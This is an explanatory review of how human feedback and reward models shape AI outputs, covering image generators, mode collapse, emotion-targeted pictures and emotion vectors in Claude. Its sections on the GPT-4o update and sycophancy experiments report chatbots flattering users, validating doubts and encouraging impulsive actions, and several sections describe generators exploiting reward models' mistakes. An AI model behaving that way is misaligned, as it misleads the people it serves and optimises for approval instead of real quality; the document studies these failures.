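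Early stopping works if developers can tell when to stop. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained an image generator on CLIP's score alone and tracked its scores from two models of human preference. After 200 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 3.4% and the preference scores had barely changed. After 400 steps, the CLIP score was up 7.3%, but the preference scores were down 2.8% and 4.4%. Stopping at 200 steps would have kept nearly half the CLIP gain and avoided most of the drop in preference scores. However, developers need a measure outside the training reward to see this, and early stopping only limits how far the generator can exploit the reward's mistakes, without correcting them.

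Combining rewards helps when their errors differ. In the larger Janus-Pro, adding the detector to the preference score raised realism from 0.47 to 0.57. But the images still had over-saturated colours and malformed objects, because neither reward reliably penalised those faults. Developers also have to choose how much weight to give each reward, which Ba and colleagues describe as resource-intensive.

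They blame part of the problem on using one target for every prompt. Some prompts allow much higher scores than others, so a generator that has already made the best possible picture of a plain grey wall can raise its score further only by exploiting the reward model. The standard loss, as they describe it, subtracts the reward from a constant. The constant doesn't affect the gradient, so the practical problem is that the loss keeps pushing for a higher score whatever the prompt.

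Their alternative sets a separate target for each prompt. The generator makes a batch of pictures, and the algorithm selects each picture for which no other in the batch is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. Training then moves the weaker pictures' scores towards those of the selected pictures, which the generator can already reach. An AI model also checks for early signs of collapse. If it finds them, it removes the unreliable reward and returns to an earlier version of the generator.

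People preferred the results in nearly 80% of comparisons, but only 48% of the pictures improved on two rewards at once, and 17% improved on all four. An average score can therefore rise while most pictures get worse in some respect.

### The GPT-4o update

A reward model that predicts ratings perfectly can still cause harm if people quickly approve of things they would later regret. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known case, the company's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

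The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users. OpenAI usually found these votes useful, since a thumbs-down tends to mean something went wrong. The new model looked good in OpenAI's standard tests. People also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users beyond what is accurate or good for them. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. Faced with the testers' unease and positive results from users, it launched the update.

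The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI put only part of the blame on the thumbs votes. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user votes had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI gives no results for a version without the votes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery the votes caused.

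The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this problem because they relied partly on the same thumbs votes, along with side-by-side choices and usage patterns. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, then training on thumbs-ups increases flattery, and a test that counts thumbs-ups shows an improvement. The expert testers had spent more time with the model and weren't limited to a vote, so they could notice something the tests didn't measure.

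In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before launches, let volunteers try some models earlier, and block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests looked good. Long-term satisfaction is a sensible target, but it is harder to use as a reward than short-term feedback, because a user who is unhappy after three months has had hundreds of replies and the training algorithm has to identify which ones were responsible.

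### What flattering replies do to people

Controlled experiments provide better evidence than one company's account. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy was in 11 language models. When people asked for general advice, the models endorsed their actions 47% more often than human advisers did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of Reddit posts where someone asked whether they had behaved badly and the community said they had.

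The researchers then ran two experiments with about 800 people each. In one, participants read about a conflict and imagined being the person who had asked for advice. They saw a reply that either endorsed this person's actions or agreed with the community's criticism. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic or one instructed not to be.

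| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of reply quality | +9% | +9% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

In the live conversations, people's belief that they were right rose by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to apologise or make amends fell by about half a point. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on these quality ratings would therefore make the chatbot more sycophantic, even if the reward model predicted every rating correctly.

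The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often, which may be why participants had a weaker desire to make amends. But participants gave their ratings straight after the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether they later changed their minds. It also measured what people intended to do, and some may have apologised anyway.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations that users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had rated thumbs up or thumbs down in ordinary use. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of the chatbot distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up votes than average.

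The pattern changed when there were signs that the harm had happened. Conversations that had distorted people's values or actions got far fewer thumbs-ups than average, while those that had distorted their beliefs about reality still got more than average. One explanation is that people can regret what they have done, but someone who believes something false doesn't know there is anything to complain about. If so, collecting votes later would catch only some of these harms.

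People recognise flattery when researchers ask about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than others, a very large gap. A thumbs-up button doesn't record whether a reply was flattering, so developers could learn more by asking separately whether it was honest and whether it was pleasant.

Asking people for considered opinions can correct hasty ratings, but people will still want different things, and some would probably still choose flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) studied what ChatGPT users wrote about the chatbot's flattery. Some lost motivation and doubted their own work once they realised the praise had been empty. Others valued the validation and used the chatbot for emotional support.

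### Why outputs become alike

Training can also narrow the range of what a generator makes, even when people sincerely like the results. Researchers call this mode collapse. One reason is that hard training exaggerates a majority preference, as with the vivid and muted images. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that another reason is raters' preference for familiar, predictable text, which it calls typicality bias.

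To test this, they used HelpSteer, a public collection of replies that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then used two base models, which had learned only to predict text, to calculate how likely each reply was. People tended to rate the more likely reply as more helpful, and this held for both models' calculations.

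The researchers describe the reward as

reward = true quality + α × log(old probability),

where α is the strength of the bias. They estimated it at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. Putting this reward into the KL-penalised objective gives a simple result for outputs of equal quality:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β).

Suppose a language model produces three equally funny jokes about coffee 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the exponent is 3, and training changes the shares to 78%, 17% and 5%. If β is 0.1 instead, the exponent is 6, and the model produces the first joke 95% of the time. This can happen even if no rater finds that joke funnier, because hard training magnifies a slight preference for the familiar.

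The evidence for the bias is fairly good, but it doesn't show how much the bias matters for creative work. The raters were judging helpfulness, and a predictable reply may be more helpful because it is easier to read. The estimates of α are also based on likelihood per token, so they wouldn't carry over exactly to whole jokes or stories.

Their own results suggest that ratings are only part of the cause. They had versions of one language model saved at different stages of training and asked each to continue poems. They measured diversity as 100% minus the average similarity between poems:

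| Stage | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% |
| After fine-tuning on example replies | 20.8% |
| After DPO on preferences | 10.8% |

About 70% of the loss came before the model had learned from any preferences. DPO then halved what remained.

Other researchers have found different patterns. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes one study in which fine-tuning on examples preserved variety and DPO reduced it, and another that traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers separating a user's turn from the chatbot's can make outputs more alike. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models are less varied than the human text they are supposed to match and others are more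 varied, and fine-tuning can increase or reduce their variety to correct this.

### Asking for several answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also suggest a remedy that needs no training, which they call verbalized sampling. Instead of asking the model for one joke, the user asks for five, along with the probability of each. A model that always gives its most typical answer will tell a stock joke when asked for one joke, but it will give a varied list when asked for a range of jokes, because a varied list is the most typical answer to that request.

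*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar gap between describing a range and producing it. Models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls, although they could state the correct probabilities.

In creative writing, verbalized sampling made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from an ordinary request. For the poems written after DPO, it raised diversity from 10.8% to about 30%, or two-thirds of the base model's level. An AI judge rated the quality as similar overall, though somewhat lower for smaller models.

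People also rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| A list | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| A list with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list. Adding the probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. So a user who wants a fresh joke can ask for five and pick one, but the probabilities are worth adding for longer pieces.

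### Similar answers from different models

If every company's model gives much the same answer, switching models won't bring back variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers turned the answers into vectors and measured their similarity, with 1 as the maximum.

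When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto for a social media page about success.

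But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.1. Any two answers to the same request will be much closer than that, because they share a topic, a length and a style. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

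Some of the effect remained under this stricter comparison. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with about 61% of all pairs in one of the original tests. The river also appeared in 80.5% of the metaphors about time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, although time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

Neither study shows that people would have done better. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might also choose it very often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small comparison with crowdsourced answers but didn't use it, because they suspected that chatbots had written most of the answers.

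Jiang and colleagues don't claim that human ratings caused the similarity, and they list training data and memorisation among other possible causes. But they found a weakness in reward models that could contribute to it. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and found that reward models' scores matched the average ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality or the raters disagreed. A reward model may therefore score one of two equally popular answers higher for no good reason, and training will then favour that answer.

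Better prompts can offset some of this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and all of them increased the measured diversity. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, so some of the extra diversity may have been in the phrasing.

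Developers can also reward variety during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several such methods, including DivPO, which favors answers that are both good and rare when selecting training pairs, and CRPO, which adds rewards for novelty and surprise. The film studio could give a frightening face a higher reward when it looks unlike the others in its batch. The studio would still need raters to check that the unusual faces were frightening, since a model can hack a reward for novelty too.

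## Experiments on fear, amusement and mood

The emotion a picture expresses can differ from the emotion it evokes in viewers. A picture of a screaming man expresses fear, but viewers may feel only curiosity. They may also feel uneasy at a picture of an empty corridor at night, even though it shows nobody expressing an emotion.

People can also recognise a picture as scary without feeling any fear, because it has the grey skin and empty eyes they know from horror films. This makes votes on scariness hard to interpret, even when there are a million of them.

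### The Nightmare Machine

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, launched the Nightmare Machine for Halloween in 2016, partly as a joke about people's fear of artificial intelligence. Visitors to its website voted on whether computer-generated faces were scary.

Yanardag, Obradovich and colleagues, in *Nightmare Machine*, a paper from 2021, explain how they made the faces. They couldn't train a generator on frightening faces because no suitable collection existed, so they worked in two stages:

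1. They trained an adversarial network on 202,599 photographs of celebrities until it could produce new faces, each 64 pixels wide and 64 pixels high.
2. They used neural style transfer, which gives one picture the textures and colours of another. An image-recognition network measures the content of the generated face and the style of a chosen picture. The algorithm then adjusts the pixels of a new image until it is close to both.

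All the faces in the study took their style from a single picture. In Engadget's *MIT taught a machine to give you nightmares* (2016), Manuel Cebrian, one of the researchers, described feeding the network a zombie face.

The website showed visitors faces at random from a fixed pool of 500, in batches of ten, and asked them to rate each one "scary" or "not scary". It rewarded them with a grid of pictures after each batch. Over nine months, more than 300,000 people from 147 countries cast 1,091,345 votes, or about 2,180 per face. Slightly more than half of the votes were "scary".

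### Predicting the votes

Yanardag and colleagues first tested whether a network could tell the scarier faces from the others. They fine-tuned an object-recognition network on the 200 faces with the most "scary" votes and the 200 with the most "not scary" votes. It classified 65% of new faces correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

Random variation in the votes probably doesn't explain the low accuracy, because with 2,180 votes, a face's share of "scary" votes is accurate to within about 2 percentage points. The network had only 200 faces to learn from, and they all had the same zombie style, so the differences between them may have been subtle.

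The researchers then tried to predict how individual visitors would vote. They used collaborative filtering, the method behind many film recommendations, which predicts a person's answers from those of people who have answered similarly. They counted "scary" as +1 and "not scary" as −1, fitted the model to 199,436 votes from 10,000 visitors, and tested it on another 85,419 votes.

They measured the error by squaring each difference between prediction and vote, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Always guessing 0 gives an error of 1, because every vote is exactly 1 away from 0. The model's error was 0.93, which sounds like almost no improvement, but it is easier to judge as a rate of correct guesses. A predictor that is right with probability p, and equally sure of every vote, does best by guessing 2p − 1 in the direction it favours. Its error is then

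√(1 − (2p − 1)²).

This equals 0.93 when p is about 0.68, so the model did roughly as well as one that guesses 68% of votes correctly.

Some of that success must come from learning which faces most people find scary. The paper gives no result for a predictor that uses only each face's average vote, so it is unclear how much the model learned about individual taste, which personal reward models try to capture.

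The researchers also grouped faces that tended to get the same vote from the same visitors. The groups people found scary were fairly close together, while the groups they found not scary were scattered. One of the scattered groups contained blurry, deformed faces and another contained dark ones. There may be more ways for a face to fail than to scare people, in which case a developer can learn little from "not scary" votes about what to fix.

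### Differences between countries

To compare countries, Yanardag and colleagues calculated how often each country's voters called each face scary. Among the 30 countries with the most voters, the United States and Canada had the most similar results. Japan and Korea also had similar results, as did Portugal and Spain.

Voters in most countries agreed about most of the ten scariest faces. One exception was a face that voters in Greece and Switzerland found especially scary, but voters in China and Taiwan mostly did not.

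Neighbouring countries may share ideas about what is frightening, but the researchers didn't report testing whether the similarities were greater than chance would produce. A country with few voters has unreliable averages, which can make it look unusual. The United States and Canada were among the five countries with the most votes, so their averages were more reliable and more likely to look alike. The voters had also chosen to visit a horror website and may not have been typical of their countries.

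### Did the faces frighten anyone?

Yanardag and colleagues recognised that someone who votes "scary" may mean only that a face looks like their idea of a frightening picture. They therefore ran a randomised trial with 752 people recruited online, and registered their plan for analysing it in advance. Each person saw one of three sets of ten faces:

- the generated faces with the most "scary" votes
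- the generated faces with the fewest "scary" votes
- photographs of real people with neutral expressions

The participants then filled in two standard psychological questionnaires. One measured anxiety by asking how calm, tense or worried they felt. The other covered five negative states, such as being afraid or upset, and five positive ones, such as being alert or inspired.

The table shows how far each group's average differed from that of the people who saw ordinary photographs, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

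| Measure | Most "scary" votes | Fewest "scary" votes |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +0.58 | +0.48 |
| Negative feelings | +0.66 | +0.59 |
| Positive feelings | −0.21 | No significant difference |

A difference of 0.58 is moderate. It means a random person from the group with the scariest faces would be more anxious than a random person from the photograph group about 66% of the time. For the group with the faces that got the fewest votes, the figure is about 63%.

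However, the two sets of generated faces didn't differ significantly on any of the three measures. On the anxiety questionnaire, the faces that voters had found least scary raised anxiety almost four-fifths as much as the ones they had found scariest.

The trial was too small to rule out a real difference. If the three groups were the same size, each had about 250 people, which is enough to detect a gap of 0.25 standard deviations about four times in five. The gap in anxiety was only about 0.1, which a trial of this size would usually miss. So the votes may have contained some information about fear, but probably not much.

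One explanation is that the votes recorded what looks scary rather than what frightens people. Another is that all 500 faces were about equally frightening because they shared the same zombie style, so voters had little difference to detect. The questionnaires may also have missed brief reactions, since they measured people's mood after ten faces rather than their response to each one.

The trial also did not show which part of the process caused the anxiety. The generated faces were small and crude as well as zombie-like, while the photographs were of real people. A fourth group, shown generated faces without the style transfer, would have separated the effect of the zombie style from that of badly drawn faces.

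If people vote for what looks scary, a generator trained on their votes will produce faces that look more like horror-film make-up but may be no more frightening. Collecting more votes wouldn't reveal the problem. A studio would have to repeat the trial with new faces generated before and after training, and compare how anxious they made people.

### The claim that votes improved the generator

In 2016, many news stories described the Nightmare Machine as a complete feedback loop. Engadget reported that the team had fed the votes back into the system and that it was producing scarier images more consistently after 200,000 votes. According to Inverse's *The MIT "Nightmare Machine" Needs Your Input for Its Horror Algorithm*, the algorithms learned from every vote which features scare people.

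The project encouraged this idea. Weisberger reported in *A.I. 'Nightmare Machine' Knows What Scares You* that the website told visitors their votes would help the algorithm "learn scariness". In Complex (2016), Iyad Rahwan, whose laboratory ran the project, described extracting features from scary images and then "refining it using crowd feedback".

The 2021 paper reports no such retraining. All the votes it analyses are on the same 500 faces, and it mentions improving the generator only as future work. In *New Media Lab algorithm brings Halloween scares to the world of AI*, an interview with MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, Yanardag also described images tailored to individuals as something for the future.

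The method gave votes few ways to affect the generated faces. The face generator learned from celebrity photographs, and style transfer copies whatever style picture the researchers choose. They could have used early votes to choose a better style picture, but the paper doesn't describe this or compare faces made before and after such a change. It does describe a large collection of ratings and a classifier that could have served as a weak reward model.

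### Changing sketches with smiles

A much smaller experiment did use people's reactions to change what a generator produced. In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) used facial expressions recorded by webcam as implicit feedback for Sketch RNN, which draws simple pictures of things like cats and crabs, one pen stroke at a time.

Sketch RNN has two parts. An encoder compresses a sketch into a list of 128 numbers, and a decoder turns such a list back into a sketch. The set of all possible lists is called the latent space. Similar lists tend to produce similar sketches, so one region of the space might contain cats with large smiling faces and another might contain scribbles. The researchers looked for the regions that made people smile:

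1. They picked random points in the latent space and had the decoder draw a sketch from each.
2. They showed the sketches to people on a website, while a network trained to recognise facial expressions measured amusement, contentment, concentration and sadness from the webcam video. They adjusted each reading for the person's average expression.
3. They trained a small network, called a critic, to predict the reactions directly from the 128 numbers.
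4. They trained another network, called an actor, to take a random list and change it so that the critic predicted a better reaction. A gate controlled how much of the original list changed.
5. To make a new sketch, they picked a random list, passed it through the actor and gave the result to the decoder.

The decoder's parameters stay the same, but every new sketch now starts from a list that the actor has changed, so the system's unsorted outputs are different.

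Engel, Hoffman and Roberts (2017), in *Latent Constraints*, introduced this method as a way to control a generator without retraining it. It needs little computation because the critic and actor work with short lists of numbers instead of whole pictures. In one experiment, each training step took about one ninety-sixth of the computation of a training step for the original generator. The critic also doesn't need the finished output, so the method works for outputs made of separate symbols, such as musical notes, where an algorithm can't pass a gradient back through the decoder.

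Optimising too hard can distort the outputs here too. Engel and colleagues trained an actor to produce faces with requested attributes, and a separate classifier recognised those attributes slightly more accurately in these faces than in real photographs (94.2% versus 93.6%). They suggest that the generated faces had exaggerated features. Penalising the actor for moving far from its starting point lowered the accuracy to 92.8% but produced more varied faces, much as a KL penalty does.

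### What the sketch experiment found

Jaques and colleagues first had to decide which expressions meant that people liked a sketch. In a pilot study, seven people looked at 30 sketches and rated their quality. Ratings correlated positively with contentment (0.58) and amusement (0.55), and negatively with concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41). The researchers therefore trained the actor to increase contentment and amusement and to reduce concentration and sadness.

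The training data came from 28 people and 334 sketches, with fewer than 70 sketches for each type of object. A reward model for whole pictures would normally need far more data, but this critic took only 128 numbers as input, and Sketch RNN already encoded similar drawings as similar numbers.

The researchers then compared sketches from the original and modified systems in two blind tests. In the first, 76 people looked at 536 sketches in random order in front of their own webcams. All four expressions changed in the intended direction, but only the increase in amusement and the decrease in sadness were statistically significant, neither by a wide margin. In the second, 79 people chose between pairs of sketches and preferred the modified system's sketch about 62% of the time (2,843 choices to 1,770).

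Facial expressions were a noisy signal. People smiled at the idea of an AI drawing pictures, or at their own faces on the screen, and one person smiled broadly at a scribble. Earlier research had found that people also smile when they are frustrated. As people saw more sketches during a session, they looked sadder and less focused, so the same sketch could get a different score depending on when it appeared.

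Adjusting for each person's average expression corrects for people who smile at everything, but not for moods that change over time. These mood changes probably made the critic less accurate. They matter less in the final comparison, because the random order spread them over both systems. The second test avoids the problem by asking people directly which sketch they preferred.

It is harder to tell what the actor had learned. The modified system drew cats with larger, smiling faces, and people may have smiled back at them, in which case drawing happy faces helped to evoke happiness. But the modified system also usually drew recognisable rhinoceroses, which the original system often failed to do, so much of the preference may have been for sketches that people could recognise.

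Engel and colleagues had shown that a critic can make outputs more realistic without human feedback, by learning which parts of the latent space real examples occupy. Jaques and colleagues could have separated the two effects by comparing their system with one improved this way, which would have shown how much the smiles added.

Researchers have since tried other bodily signals. For example, *Introducing ReTiNA-Cinema* (2026) describes a system that alters a film's images in response to a viewer's brain activity, though its effect on the viewer's emotions is still untested.

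### Aiming for a particular mood

Researchers now also train image generators to evoke a chosen emotion. They often describe the target with two numbers, valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). Contentment has high valence and low arousal, while fear has low valence and high arousal.

In *EmoFeedback²*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Stable Diffusion on ratings of valence and arousal. Five people rated each existing picture on scales from 1 to 9. If their ratings varied widely, or differed a lot from an initial estimate based on the picture's emotion category, three more people rated the picture. The researchers then dropped the highest and lowest scores and averaged the other six. The final dataset had 14,563 pictures for training and 1,000 for testing.

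Next, they trained a general-purpose vision-language model to predict these ratings and an emotion category, such as awe or disgust. They rewarded it for coming within half a point of the average human rating. They then trained the image generator with Flow-GRPO, rewarding it when the vision-language model's estimates for a picture were close to the target valence and arousal.

The finished system also has a second form of feedback, which changes the prompt but not the generator. The generator makes eight pictures, and the vision-language model compares the best and worst, then rewrites the prompt, for instance by adding smoke or a darker sky. The system does this three times.

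Shu and colleagues compared the results with four other generators, using a separate automatic predictor of valence and arousal. They also asked 20 people to rate 500 pictures without knowing the targets. The table shows the average distance from the target, where lower is better:

| Generator | Valence, automatic | Valence, people | Arousal, automatic | Arousal, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmotiCrafter | 1.18 | 1.02 | 1.49 | 1.13 |
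| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.27 | 0.99 |
| FLUX | 1.14 | 0.98 | 1.31 | 0.94 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.90 |
| EmoFeedback² | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

When the researchers raised the target valence and kept the prompt the same, people also saw the intended change in 87% of pairs of neighbouring pictures, compared with 71% for the next best system. These human ratings show that the generator hadn't merely learned to exploit an automatic predictor's errors.

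Human ratings seem to have been essential to the reward. When the researchers used the same vision-language model without training it on human ratings, the valence error was 0.81 instead of 0.51.

Most of the improvement was possible without training the generator. The original Stable Diffusion model had a valence error of 1.12. Training it with the reward lowered this to 0.62, rewriting the prompts without training lowered it to 0.68, and doing both lowered it to 0.51. The untrained generator could already make much more emotional pictures if the prompt described them well, and training mostly made it do so without the extra description.

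### Looking sad and making people sad

It is less clear whose emotion the EmoFeedback² experiment measured. Shu and colleagues instructed the vision-language model to score the valence of the picture itself, from very sad to very happy, and to consider facial expressions. But their instructions for rewriting prompts defined valence as the emotion that the picture evokes. The 20 participants rated the emotion they perceived, which they may not have felt.

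Some of the published examples clearly vary the emotion that the subject expresses. As the target valence and arousal rise, a person on a ledge goes from looking grave to laughing, and a skeleton in a blue cape goes from frightening to amused. Viewers might well agree that the laughing person is happier without becoming happier themselves. The researchers could have used questionnaires like those in the Nightmare Machine trial to test whether the pictures affect viewers' mood.

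Two numbers also describe an emotion only loosely. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and intense, so a picture could meet the studio's target by making people angry rather than afraid.

The target also doesn't specify how the generator should reach it. In *Balancing Emotional Alignment and Semantic Consistency in Image Generation*, Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the target emotion for the prompt "a sunny meadow". An earlier system turned the meadow into a festival at one extreme and a night scene at the other. A festival may well be more exciting than a meadow, but it isn't what the user requested. A reward for emotion alone could encourage such changes, because altering the scene is an easy way to improve the score.

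Dang and colleagues make each picture twice from the same prompt and starting noise, once with the target emotion and once with a neutral one. Training rewards the emotional version for reaching its target and penalises it for moving too far from the neutral version. They measure that distance with CLIP instead of comparing pixels, so the light and colours can change more freely than the objects. They report more accurate emotions and a better match to the prompt than the earlier system, but somewhat lower image quality.

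The strength of this penalty is hard for a horror studio to choose. Some scenes aren't frightening under any lighting, so a generator that has to keep every object in place may be unable to evoke much fear.

### Testing expressed and evoked emotion separately

In *EmoGenie* (October 2026), Xing, Gao and colleagues wrote 400 prompts to test expressed emotion and another 400 to test evoked emotion. The first set described people with particular expressions, such as an enraged artist with clenched fists. The second described scenes that should affect the viewer, such as a huge glacier or a dark corridor with no visible end.

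Eight image generators each made one picture per prompt, and the researchers kept all 6,400. Fifteen people judged every picture. For the expressed-emotion pictures, they chose the emotion the person in the picture was showing, and for the evoked-emotion pictures, they chose the emotion they felt themselves. A picture counted as a success if the intended emotion got the most votes or tied for the most.

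The table gives the success rates for five of the generators, with fear shown separately:

| Generator | Expressed, all | Expressed fear | Evoked, all | Evoked fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 48% | 0% | 59% | 56% |
| FLUX.2 | 73% | 43% | 73% | 74% |
| Seedream 5.0 | 77% | 20% | 73% | 92% |
| Qwen-Image | 82% | 47% | 77% | 90% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 91% | 87% | 75% | 90% |

A generator can do well at frightening scenes and badly at frightened people. Seedream 5.0 succeeded with 92% of the scenes but only 20% of the people. Raters often mistook fear for surprise, which also involves wide eyes and an open mouth. Seedream did far worse than GPT-Image-2 at frightened faces, although the two did about equally well at frightening scenes.

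Other emotions showed the opposite pattern. The generators succeeded in drawing angry people in 40% to 77% of attempts, depending on the generator, but no generator evoked anger in more than 38% of its attempts, and one never did. One prompt described graffiti on a freshly painted wall. People may need to feel that someone has wronged them or someone they care about, and damage to a stranger's wall may not be enough. Raters often said they felt disgust instead.

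The raters also agreed less about their own feelings than about other people's expressions. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.45 for feelings and 0.68 for expressions. If they had used all the categories about equally often, two raters would have chosen the same emotion roughly 52% of the time for feelings and 73% for expressions.

A high success rate therefore doesn't mean that each picture affects most people in the intended way. If the 15 votes are divided among several emotions, fear can win with five or six. A generator with a 90% success rate for fear could be making many pictures that frighten only a minority of viewers.

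Even the votes on evoked emotion may not show what people felt, because raters had to choose an emotion and the list, unlike the one for expressed emotion, didn't include "neutral". Someone who felt nothing when looking at a dark corridor would probably have chosen "fear", because that is what such pictures are supposed to evoke. EmoGenie's question is better than the Nightmare Machine's, but the answers can't fully separate feeling an emotion from recognising the intended one.

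Xing and colleagues trained a model to predict the ratings, but they didn't use the ratings to retrain the generators. The model could in principle serve as a reward model. Its predictions for new pictures had a rank correlation of 0.84 with people's average ratings for valence, but only 0.48 for arousal. The general-purpose models they tested did worse on both. The reward would therefore reflect whether a picture is unpleasant much better than how strongly people react to it, so a generator trained on it might learn to make gloomy pictures instead of terrifying ones.

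## What trained models represent about human emotion

People who say that a model "has learned fear" could mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It predicts which outputs people call frightening | Its scores match people's ratings of outputs that were not in its training data |
| It makes outputs that frighten people | People who see its outputs become more afraid than people who see comparable outputs |
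| It has an internal representation of fear that affects its behaviour | A pattern in its calculations appears in new frightening situations, and altering the pattern alters what the model does |
| It feels fear | Nobody has an agreed test |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others. The Nightmare Machine's classifier predicted votes on scary faces with modest success, but it couldn't draw a face. The project's pictures, made with style transfer, made people more anxious than ordinary photographs did, but style transfer doesn't require a representation of fear. A scalar reward model might predict fear ratings from dark colours and fangs alone. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out what it represents, and they have mostly done so with language models.

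### Finding emotions inside Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. Each layer of a language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers looked for a pattern in these numbers for each of 171 emotion words, including "afraid", "blissful" and "hostile":

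1. Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, about 205,000 in all. The instructions told it to convey the emotion without using the word or a direct synonym.
2. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. For each emotion, they averaged the results over its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. What remained was a vector, or direction, for that emotion.
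4. They removed from each vector the main patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text.

The researchers can then measure how strongly any new text activates the "afraid" vector. They can also add the vector to the model's activations while it runs, which they call steering, and see what changes.

The researchers first tested the vectors on a large collection of other documents, and each vector responded most strongly to passages that fitted its emotion. They then tried prompts that differed only in a number. When a user reported taking a painkiller, a higher dose activated the "afraid" vector more and the "calm" vector less. The wording was otherwise the same, so the vectors must have responded to the danger and not just to frightening words.

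### Preferences and behaviour

To see whether the vectors affected the model's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues described 64 activities, asked Claude which it would prefer in every possible pair, and turned the answers into Elo scores. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74). These correlations could exist just because the model associates activities such as fraud with hostility. To test whether the vectors affect the scores, the researchers steered the model as it processed the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered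 them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been winning half its comparisons would win about 77% of them with "blissful" added, or 15% with "hostile" added.

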